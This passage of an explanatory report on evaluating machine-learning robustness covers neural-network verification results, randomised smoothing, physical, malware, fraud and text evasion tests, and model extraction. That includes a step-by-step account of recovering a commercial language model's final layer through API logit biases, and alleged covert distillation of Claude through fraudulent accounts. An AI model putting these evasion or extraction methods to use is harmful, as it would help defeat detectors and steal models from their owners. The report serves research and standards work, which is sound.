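Research groups compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how 13 programs did on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 94% of the questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108 answers. A deliberately simple entry, which runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds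 without splitting, settled 1,551.

The 94% makes the field look better than it is, because 1,080 of the questions concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the other networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
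| Two networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but it accounts for only 18 questions, and some of those let the attacker change just one pixel. The transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller and have two or three layers, but α,β-CROWN left over a third of their questions unsettled at a budget of 1/255. The transformer set excludes the easiest questions and most of those with counterexamples. The traffic-sign networks restrict many internal values to +1 or −1, and no program proved robustness on any question about them. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a laboratory can verify a product, because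 the type of network, the budget and the training matter at least as much.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures and may also make it less robust. One set of verification questions uses two CIFAR-10 networks that its proposer describes as state of the art for certified robustness. At a budget of 8/255, the better one has a certified accuracy of 35.5% and classifies 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. The top model on RobustBench classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack at the same budget, and 93.6% of unaltered pictures. The 35.5% is proven, while the 75.28% is an upper bound, so the difference in robustness may be smaller than these figures suggest.

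The time limit also affects the result. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two networks at a perturbation budget of 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures. For the narrower network, the verifier certified 66.0% of pictures and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wider network, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, which gives a range of 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network could therefore be more robust. With a pass mark of 65%, the narrower network passes, but the wider one's result is undetermined. A standard that relies on verification has to fix the time limit and state how to count inputs on which the verifier runs out of time.

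Verifiers also contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Some of these answers were invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous than false proofs because anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network.

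False proofs are harder to catch, since the organisers usually learn of one only when another program finds a valid counterexample. A program called ACT reported all 200 transformer questions as proved, against 123 for the overall winner, and received full marks. These results may be correct, but the set's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they had removed most of the questions with counterexamples. Another set contains hidden counterexamples to test for this fault, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check.

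Even a correct proof may not hold exactly for the deployed network, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and the deployed network rounds its numbers. The organisers run every counterexample in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues concede that answers very close to the decision boundary can still depend on the implementation.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing only requires running the model many times, whereas branch and bound needs the model's weights and becomes slow on large networks. The supplier adds a voting step around the model, which makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, and returns the label that the model gives most often.

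Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change such a vote withstands. If there are two labels and the model gives the winning one to noisy copies with probability *p*, the vote cannot change for any alteration with an ℓ2 size below

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

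The proof is based on the worst model that still gives the winning label to a share *p* of the noisy copies. This model has a straight decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, the boundary is 0.64 away. If the attacker moves the picture 0.3 towards it, the winning label's share drops from 90% to about 75%. At 0.64 the share reaches 50% and the vote can flip. Any other model with the same *p* gives the winning label at least as large a share after the same move.

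Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies to identify the likely winner and 100,000 more to estimate *p*, accepting a 0.1% risk that the certified radius was too large. If 90% of the 100,000 copies agree on the winner, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is about 0.63. With 90% agreement among only 1,000 copies, the radius is about 0.55.

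The larger sample took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At the ImageNet rate, 1,000 images would take about 31 hours, though newer hardware would be faster. The 0.1% risk applies to each image separately, so on average one in 1,000 certificates could be false.

The certificate covers the vote, not the original model, so the bank would have to run the vote on every upload. It could use fewer copies than the tester but would get more inconclusive results. With 100 copies, the procedure took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and gave no label for 12% of the pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also alter a picture to bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system often gives no label. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to classify.

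In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used smoothing to limit what a model's answers reveal about individual inputs and training data. They found that it did not protect against extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy of the model on its answers.

### Estimating how often a model fails

A tester can also estimate the probability that a random disturbance causes an error. They can try many disturbances and count the errors, but good models fail so rarely under noise that this takes a very large number of trials. If a million noisy copies of an input produce no errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Measuring a rate of one in 100 million to within about 10% would take about 10 billion copies.

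*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which needs less computation because it approaches the rare event in stages. A tester might start with 1,000 noisy copies and keep the 100 that come closest to causing an error. They then duplicate these and vary them at random until there are 1,000 again, following the original noise distribution but rejecting any that fall below the level already reached. Each round reaches an event about a tenth as likely as the last. If the copies reach the decision boundary after eight rounds, the failure probability is about one in 100 million. The method also produces examples of inputs that cause errors.

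In high dimensions, the inputs that fail can be extremely rare and still very close to the original input, so a very low probability of failure does not rule out an adversarial example. For the detector that adds up 10,000 pixels, random noise of one unit per pixel has an ℓ2 length of 100, but the nearest point at which the detector errs is only 10 away.

Randomised smoothing turns probabilities under noise into a guarantee against attackers only because it replaces the model's prediction with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. If the model labels 90% of those copies correctly, no attack within the certified radius can change the vote, even though the model itself mislabels one noisy copy in ten.

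### Attacks outside the certified set

A certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set, and attackers can make changes outside it. The people who wore masks and wigs to fool ID.me, for example, were not limited to changing each pixel by a few brightness levels. A certificate may also cover less than its radius suggests when changes are measured in a different norm. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 does not cover changing every value by one brightness level.

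Defenders of certification can answer that attack tests have the same limit, since robust accuracy also applies only to a stated budget. Within that budget, a sound proof settles whether a better attack exists. Researchers can also certify robustness to other kinds of change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes forms of smoothing that allow larger changes in some directions than in others, and the verification competition includes questions about camera movement, slanted images and reworded text.

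So far, these wider sets are either very small or only approximate the real change. The camera questions cover movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. For slanted images, a second neural network generates the distorted pictures, and the proof covers only pictures that network can produce. The text questions represent each sentence as 30 numbers and draw a box around the numbers for its known rewordings. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

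The objection is weakest for models with few inputs. One set of competition questions tests whether a safety property holds for every state within the bounds of a control system with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, proving the property in six and finding a counterexample in the other six. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a forger might do with a photograph of a driving licence.

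## Evasion tests for real systems

A pixel budget describes an attacker who edits a digital picture and wants the result to look unchanged, but many attackers do neither. Someone who puts a white sticker on a black part of a road sign changes those pixels by far more than the usual limit of 8 brightness levels, but cannot control how the sign looks from every distance. A malware author can rewrite thousands of bytes that no user will see. A loan applicant can misstate their income but cannot edit the credit bureau's records. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard research test, which measures accuracy on altered inputs, applies to real deployments.

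A test for these attackers has to specify which properties the altered object must keep for the attack to be useful, and how the laboratory checks them.

### Stickers on road signs

An attacker who sticks a printed pattern on a road sign cannot adjust it as a car approaches, so the pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks of this kind work on production cars. They reproduced three attacks that hide a sign from a recognition system. The cars' software is secret, so they designed the attack patterns on two types of publicly available model and hoped the patterns would transfer to the cars. Of the four cars they tested, two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of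 pattern, sign and car.

The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph across a rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres away. They tested on sunny afternoons, used a light meter to check that the light stayed between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, and ran each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed every unaltered sign. Only two of the 30 combinations succeeded, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, and both did so in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for patterns transferred to other models.

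The cars' memory may explain much of the gap. In a separate trial, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for as little as one second and then hid it for up to a minute. Three of the four cars still responded when they drove past the sign's position. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while a sticker meant to make the car detect a false sign has to work only once.

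Suppose there are five such moments and an attack has a 50% chance of working at each. A hiding attack has to work at all five, so it succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A false sign has to work at only one, which gives it a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Averaging over video frames, as earlier papers did, would give 50% for both. Even with white-box access, one hiding attack fooled a model in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would hide the sign for a whole approach only 6.6% of the time. Their formula treats the moments as independent, so it could underestimate an attack that tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all.

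Three runs per combination are also very few, since an attack that works 60% of the time still has a 6% chance of failing all three. The low speed may have helped the cars too, by giving them far more time to recognise the sign than they would have on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph.

Lighting can also affect the result. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) drew patterns in fluorescent ink that is invisible until the attacker shines ultraviolet light on it. They report a 98.31% success rate in low light, and a laboratory that tested only in afternoon sun could easily miss the attack. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places patches along the edges of signs, tested printed versions from several distances and angles. A standard would have to specify all these conditions, along with the sign, the size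 and position of the pattern, the car's route and speed, and the number of runs. It should count success per approach, because a driver needs to read the sign once each time.

### Files and transactions that must still work

A malware detector usually converts a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests. Researchers can edit this list directly and report that the detector's output changed, but the edited list may not correspond to any program that runs. Attackers need a real file that evades the detector and still does its damage.

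In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) checked how often altered Android malware still works. They ran the original and altered versions of each app on a physical phone, using software that navigated the app's screens and recorded its calls to security-relevant Android functions. An altered app passed if it ran without fatal errors and made every monitored call that the original had made. The table compares their attack with two earlier ones.

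| Attack | Installs | Runs without fatal errors | Makes the same monitored calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Most of ADE's files no longer worked, but all of them would have passed a test that checked only whether apps install. AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin, a widely studied detector, with 84% of apps, but Scano and colleagues estimated that only 48% both evaded it and still worked. They multiplied the evasion rate by the average share of apps that worked, which assumes that broken and working apps evade equally often. A test should instead check whether each evading file works.

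An evasion test should include a control. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures came from apps that broke even when unpacked and rebuilt without changes, and in the other two the monitoring software's record was incomplete. Without a control, a laboratory could blame the attack for faults in its own tools. *Tarallo* (2025), an attack on detectors that monitor what a program does, preserved the malware's function in 89% of cases. Its evaluation separates attacks on recorded behaviour from attacks with real files.

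Some fields in a financial record depend on others. A loan's monthly instalment, for example, follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term. Borrowing 10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months costs 332.14 a month. If an attack raises the amount to 10,100 and changes nothing else, the record is inconsistent, and a simple check could reject it before it reaches the model.

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults and compared three ways of handling such rules under the same perturbation budget. When they ran an ordinary attack and then discarded the impossible records, an average of 3.7 successful records remained. When they recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack, they got 2,071. When they also froze the fields that a borrower cannot change, they got 2,832.3, and every altered record was valid. A laboratory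 that only filtered the records afterwards would have judged a vulnerable model almost immune.

Freezing fields had the opposite effect on a set of online card payments, cutting the number of valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. The model seems to rely mostly on information that a fraudster cannot alter. Listing fields as attacker-controlled when they are not can make a sound detector look weak, so the list is part of the test specification.

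These counts do not measure whether an attack is profitable. Zeng and colleagues count any changed prediction, which could include a good loan that the model now marks as a likely default, and they acknowledge that their budget does not account for money. A thief who cuts a purchase from €900 to €9 may evade the detector but loses nearly all of the gain. A test could require the altered payment to keep a stated share of its original value.

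An evasion test for a fraud detector should also measure success on fraudulent payments alone. In one of the datasets, only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a detector that approved every payment would be 99.83% accurate. The query budget should also be set carefully, because *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out that card fraudsters have no separate trial stage and every query is a real transaction.

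### Text that must keep its meaning

Evasion tests for text have to preserve its meaning. An altered sentence is an adversarial example only if a person would still give it the original label, as Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Early attacks added spaces or changed a few characters to fool classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Recent language models resist these simple changes better.

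Limiting the number of altered words does not ensure that a text keeps its meaning. Adding "not" to "I would recommend this hotel" changes one word and reverses the review, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct. An attacker could also replace almost every word without changing the opinion.

A laboratory therefore needs human judges. Suppose a filter catches 1,000 abusive messages, and an attack gets altered versions of 300 past it. Readers who don't know which messages have been altered judge that 180 of the 300 are still abusive. The attack's success rate is 18%, not 30%. The specification has to state how many readers judge each message, what question they answer and what happens when they disagree. Software that scores similarity of meaning would be cheaper, but it is another model whose errors an attack can exploit.

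Defences of language models against malicious instructions also need adaptive evaluation.

### The model and the system around it

Wang and colleagues found that some systems resisted patterns that could fool models. But a weakness in one small model can also leave a whole system open to attack.

Gmail scans attachments for known malware and then uses a classifier called Magika to identify each file's type, so it can send PDFs to a PDF scanner and programs to a program scanner. An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious file sent to the wrong scanner. Google had published the model it used in Gmail, so Nasr and colleagues had white-box access. With Google's permission, they attacked it using files in seven common formats, changing only bytes that each format allows to vary. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases.

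That figure is a rate for the model. For the system, the researchers report a demonstration in which a malicious PDF reached a second account of their own. They also had to bypass older checks, including rules based on the file's extension. One success shows that the system can fail, but not how often. The researchers confirmed that the malware still worked for the files in this demonstration, but did not confirm this for any others.

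Preprocessing affects how much of the model's input a given budget can change. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from its beginning, middle and end. Changing three of those bytes alters a negligible part of a file of several megabytes but 0.2% of the model's input, and changes elsewhere in the file have no effect on the model. The laboratory should change the file that the attacker would submit and let the system process it.

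When a system has several sensors, the result of an evasion test depends on how the system combines them. If a car brakes when either its camera or its radar detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide the obstacle but only one to cause false braking. Multiplying the sensors' separate failure rates could underestimate how often both fail, since the same object might confuse both, so the laboratory has to present the object to the complete system.

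Human review helps only with the cases that reach a reviewer. *FRAUD-RLA* notes that card fraud investigators see only the transactions that the system rates most likely to be fraudulent. An attack that lowers this rating therefore evades both the model and the investigators, without having to look innocent to a person. A test that assumes someone inspects every transaction would overstate the protection that review provides. The specification should state how the system selects cases for review and how many the staff can handle.

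System tests are slow and expensive, and they often do not show which part stopped an attack. If Gmail had blocked the altered PDF, the cause might have been Magika or the rule about extensions, and a later change to that rule could let the attack through. A model test can run thousands of attacks and locate the weakness. A laboratory needs both, and its report should give the two results separately.

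### Whether attackers compute gradients

Many practitioners doubt that gradient attacks deserve so much attention. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities that could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the US organisation MITRE. Some were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose, and others would not have achieved an attacker's goals.

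*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients and usually cannot query it, and the features constrain one another. The paper cites researchers who consider simple, blind changes the most practical attack. Simple changes can reduce detection, as Scano and colleagues found when they submitted 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners detected the original apps. Signing the apps with a different certificate, without changing the code, reduced this to 22%, and the full DroidBreaker attack reduced it to 13%.

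The main reply is that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues. The Gmail experiments support this. With white-box access, changing ten bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. An attacker with only one substitute model, trained from a different random start, succeeded 35% of the time, but training more substitutes brought the success rate close to the white-box figure. The white-box result was therefore a rough estimate of what an attacker without the weights could achieve with more computing power.

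The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because a successful evasion raises no alarm. Even a victim who finds the file later may not be able to tell how the attacker chose the changes.

But a worst-case test covers only the changes it allows. After the Gmail attack, Google adopted a defence that scrambles Magika's input with a secret key. Attackers who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found, however, that the defence can still fail if someone changes many bytes at random, and malware authors have no reason to limit themselves to 50. Some worst-case results also don't carry over to products, as the failures on production cars show.

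Both sides therefore support including low-effort attacks in a standard, and the reply also supports keeping the white-box attack. For the bank's detector, the white-box attacker could make any change that leaves the forged licence readable and its false details intact. A separate fixed list could cover cropping, blurring, glare and photographs of a screen. The laboratory should report the two results separately, since a detector could resist every optimised change in the white-box test and still accept a forgery with one corner cropped off.

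## Measuring how easily a model can be extracted

Unlike an evasion test, which needs only one model and a count of its errors, an extraction test produces a copy of the model that the laboratory then has to evaluate. How good the copy is depends on what the attacker wants it for.

### What counts as a copy

An attacker who plans to sell a licence checker wants an accurate copy, one that gives the correct labels. One who plans to rehearse forgeries in private wants a copy that agrees with the bank's detector, even when the detector is wrong. Others want the model's parameters, which would give them white-box access.

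A copy can be accurate without agreeing closely with the original. Suppose the detector labels 900 of 1,000 test licences correctly. One copy also gets 900 right but makes its 100 mistakes on different licences. The two disagree on 200 licences, so the copy's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the detector, is 80%. Another copy gives the detector's answer on all 1,000, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy is also 90%, but its fidelity is 100%, so any forgery in the set that passes the copy also passes the detector.

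*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, also describes a stricter goal called functional equivalence, which requires the copy to give the same output as the original on every possible input. A laboratory cannot establish this by comparing outputs on a sample of inputs, but it follows if the attacker has recovered the exact parameters.

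### Solving for the parameters

For some models, recovering the parameters takes only school algebra. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds an intercept and converts the total into a probability *p*. The total is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so anyone who sees the probability can calculate the total.

An example detector has weights (2, −1) and intercept 0.5, so its log-odds are 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5. The attacker knows the type of model but none of the three numbers, and sends three queries.

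| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first answer is the intercept, 0.5. Raising *x*₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the log-odds, so the first weight is 2. Raising *x*₂ from 0 to 1 subtracts 1, so the second weight is −1. The attacker now has the intercept and both weights, which are the whole model. With *d* features, the attack takes *d* + 1 queries, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

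Rounding the probabilities to two decimals barely helps the defender. The attacker then sees 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and calculates weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and an intercept of 0.49. Returning only labels protects the model more. The attacker can still find points on the decision boundary by repeated halving, as in a label-only evasion attack, but cannot determine the scale of the weights from labels. A model with weights (4, −2) and intercept 1 gives the same label on every input, so a copy with those parameters would have perfect fidelity even though the parameters are wrong.

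Neural networks that use ReLU are harder to solve, but they consist of straight pieces, and the joins between the pieces reveal the weights. Consider a network with one input and one neuron:

*f*(*x*) = 3 · ReLU(2*x* − 1) + 1

At *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.1 the output is 1, so the function is flat there. At 0.9 and 1 the outputs are 3.4 and 4, which gives a slope of 6. The two lines meet at *x* = 0.5, where the neuron switches on. The attacker can write the function as 6 · ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + 1, which is identical to the original. They cannot tell whether the developer's weights were 2 and 3 or another pair with a product of 6, but this does not affect any output.

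With many inputs, the change in slope across a join gives all of one neuron's weights up to a common factor. The attacker finds a join for each neuron in the first layer, calculates and removes that layer's effect, then does the same for the next layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this method to recover a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They needed about three million queries and less than an hour of computing, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about one part in 33 million. The attack required very precise numerical outputs. Later researchers used labels alone to extract networks of up to about a million parameters, which are still tiny by commercial standards.

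### The final layer of a production language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of a large commercial language model through its interface. Nobody has published a way to recover all the weights of such a model this way.

A language model turns a prompt into a hidden state, which is a list of *h* numbers. The final layer multiplies that list by a matrix with one row for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while *h* is a few thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

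A model with three tokens and two hidden numbers shows how this reveals the layer. Suppose the matrix rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and three prompts produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 0). The scores are then (2, 1, 3), (1, 3, 4) and (4, 0, 4). The attacker sees only the scores, but can work out that the third set equals 2.4 times the first minus 0.8 times the second. More prompts would add nothing new because every set of scores is a combination of the same two, so the hidden size must be 2.

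Carlini and colleagues did the same with thousands of prompts, using a standard matrix decomposition to count the independent directions. The decomposition also recovers the final layer, up to a change of coordinates that does not affect the model's outputs.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias to chosen tokens. A large enough bias put any token among those reported, and the attackers then subtracted the bias to get the token's original score relative to a reference token. Recovering the final layer of the Ada model took fewer than 20 million queries and cost about $4. For the larger Babbage model, it took fewer than 40 million and cost about $12. The researchers also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they withheld at OpenAI's request, and estimated that recovering its full final layer would cost under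 $2,000.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack. Stopping users from combining biases with log-probabilities makes the attack much more expensive, although the researchers also described slower versions that need only one of the two. A test specification for extraction therefore has to list every option the interface offers, since a setting added for users' convenience can determine the result.

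The attack recovered the final layer of Ada but none of the layers that compute the hidden state, so it did not produce a working copy. Because fidelity cannot describe this kind of partial success, the researchers measured how far the recovered weights were from the true ones.

### Training a substitute

Most extraction attacks copy the target model's behaviour rather than its parameters, by training a substitute model on its outputs. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on such attacks, and the largest group, with 47 papers, covers image classifiers.

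The result depends partly on which images the attacker has. Someone attacking the bank's detector might have licences from the same source as its training data, licences from another country, or only holiday photographs. In a data-free attack, the attacker has no real images and uses a second model to generate queries. Such attacks usually take millions of queries, while most experiments with real images use fewer than 50,000. On CIFAR-10, data-free attacks use at least 100 queries for every picture in the target's training set, and Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that they threaten models that perform complex tasks.

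More detailed answers also help the attacker. Earlier experiments found that attackers make better copies from probabilities than from labels, and better ones still from explanations, such as a map of the regions that influenced a decision. An attacker can also start from a public model already trained on similar pictures, so the copy has less to learn from the target.

An attacker who wants to copy only part of the target's behaviour may need even fewer queries. In one experiment, attackers who copied a classifier's behaviour on a few of its classes got better results than attackers who used the same number of queries to copy its behaviour on all of them. For example, someone who forges only New Jersey licences needs to copy only how a detector handles those licences, so a test that scores the copy on licences from all states could understate the risk.

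Many published attacks would exceed the query limits of real services. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed systems in which outsiders usually could not query the model at all. Unlimited access was the second most common arrangement, and some systems allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries.

Counting queries also leaves out most of the attacker's cost. At an assumed price of $1.50 per 1,000 pictures, 50,000 queries cost $75, but the attacker must also collect the pictures, choose an architecture and train the substitute, perhaps many times. Oliynyk and colleagues know of no settled way to estimate what a model costs to build, so a tester cannot easily tell whether copying it would be cheaper than building it.

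### Fidelity and its baseline

A model can have a high fidelity score without any extraction. Two competent models trained for the same task agree on most inputs because both are usually right. If the detector labels 95% of uploaded licences "genuine", a program that always answers "genuine" has a fidelity of 95%.

A tester needs a baseline, which is the fidelity of a model built without querying the target. If the copy agrees with the target on 88% of inputs and the baseline model agrees on 85%, the queries raised agreement by three percentage points, removing a fifth of the baseline model's disagreement. Without the baseline, a reader would probably take 88% as a sign of a successful attack.

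The baseline also exposes a fault in the specification for the bank's detector, which passes if fidelity is at most 80%. If a model trained without queries already agrees with the detector on 85% of inputs, the detector fails before anyone attacks it. The supplier could pass only by selling a detector whose answers differ more from those of other competent models, perhaps because it makes more mistakes. A limit on the gain over the baseline would avoid this, but it would have to account for how much gain is possible, since three points matter more above a baseline of 96% than above one of 50%.

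The baseline model should have the same architecture and starting weights as the substitute and be trained on the same pictures, but its labels should come from a source other than the target, such as public records or human annotators. If the substitute starts from a public model and the baseline starts from random weights, the laboratory will credit the queries with accuracy that came from the public model.

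Measuring small gains also requires a large test set. If the two scores are treated as independent, a three-point gap measured on 5,000 images has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. On 500 images the margin is about four points, so the gap could be due to chance. Comparing both models on the same images usually narrows the margin, but training each model several times may reveal further variation.

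Evasion attacks operate near a model's decision boundaries, where accuracy and fidelity on ordinary inputs do not show how similar two models are. Researchers therefore measure transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the original. Transferability depends heavily on how they make the examples. Among 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared, the largest permitted change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 on the perturbation scale. Examples with larger changes generally transfer more easily, so the papers' scores cannot be used to rank the extraction methods.

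### Recommendations without an accepted benchmark

Oliynyk and colleagues give the fullest published advice on designing these experiments. Before starting, a researcher should state:

- what data the attacker has, and whether any of it overlaps with the target's training or test data;
- whether the attacker knows the target's architecture, in which case the substitute may share it;
- which models started from pre-trained weights, and on what data;
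- whether the target returns labels, probabilities or explanations;
- the query budget, preferably including any queries used to validate the copy.

During the experiment, the researcher should report both accuracy and fidelity, give the target's own accuracy for comparison, and leave any standard test set unchanged. The number of queries should appear alongside some measure of difficulty, such as the size of the target or its training set. New attacks should face earlier attacks with the same assumptions, and the researcher should remove each new component in turn to see whether it helps. (These earlier attacks serve as the paper's "baselines". It does not ask for a model trained without queries, so a laboratory that followed the advice to the letter could still report the 88% alone.)

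The remaining advice is that researchers should try attacks on real services and against current defences, publish failures, release their code and disclose serious weaknesses responsibly. Testing a real service needs care because copying a model, even for research, could harm its owner's intellectual property. A service may also change during the test, which makes the result impossible to repeat.

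By this list, the bank's extraction test is underspecified. It fixes the method, the query images and the number of queries (50,000), but leaves open where the images come from and whether the substitute starts from a public model, so two laboratories could make different choices and get different fidelity scores.

The advice also distinguishes the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs, but it does not set the budget. A copy might stop improving after 20,000 queries even if the rules allow 50,000. Plotting fidelity against queries would show this, much as a curve of robust accuracy shows the effect of ε. The laboratory would still need to know which point on the curve determines the result.

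The literature is little help with that choice. Few of the 47 papers define the attacker explicitly, and none of the three metrics appears in every paper. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the attacks into 24 combinations of data, architecture and output. A quarter of the combinations had no papers, and none had more than 11. All but two papers used CIFAR-10 or one of two collections of tiny greyscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and none tested an attack on a vision transformer.

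The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, includes several extraction methods, and ML-Doctor, released in 2022, runs extraction alongside attacks on training data. These tools save a laboratory some programming, but they don't provide an agreed query budget or a pass mark. No extraction benchmark is as widely accepted as RobustBench is for evasion, and there is no standard combination of extraction attacks comparable to AutoAttack.

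A laboratory cannot prove that a model resists extraction, although it can sometimes prove resistance to evasion. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory is insufficient to quantify the limits of extraction under different constraints. A failed extraction therefore shows only that one method failed with one budget, and a better method may succeed.

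### Copying of commercial language models

In 2026, AI companies accused competitors of extracting their models on a far larger scale than in these experiments. The accusers call this distillation, a term that also covers the common and legitimate practice of training a small model on a larger one's answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, routinely distills its own models, and objects when others distill them covertly and without permission.

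In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) names the seven as Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table gives the main counts, all of which are Anthropic's allegations.

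| Company accused | Exchanges attributed | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before late February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | before late February 2026 | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before late February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | Anthropic |
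| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Infobae |
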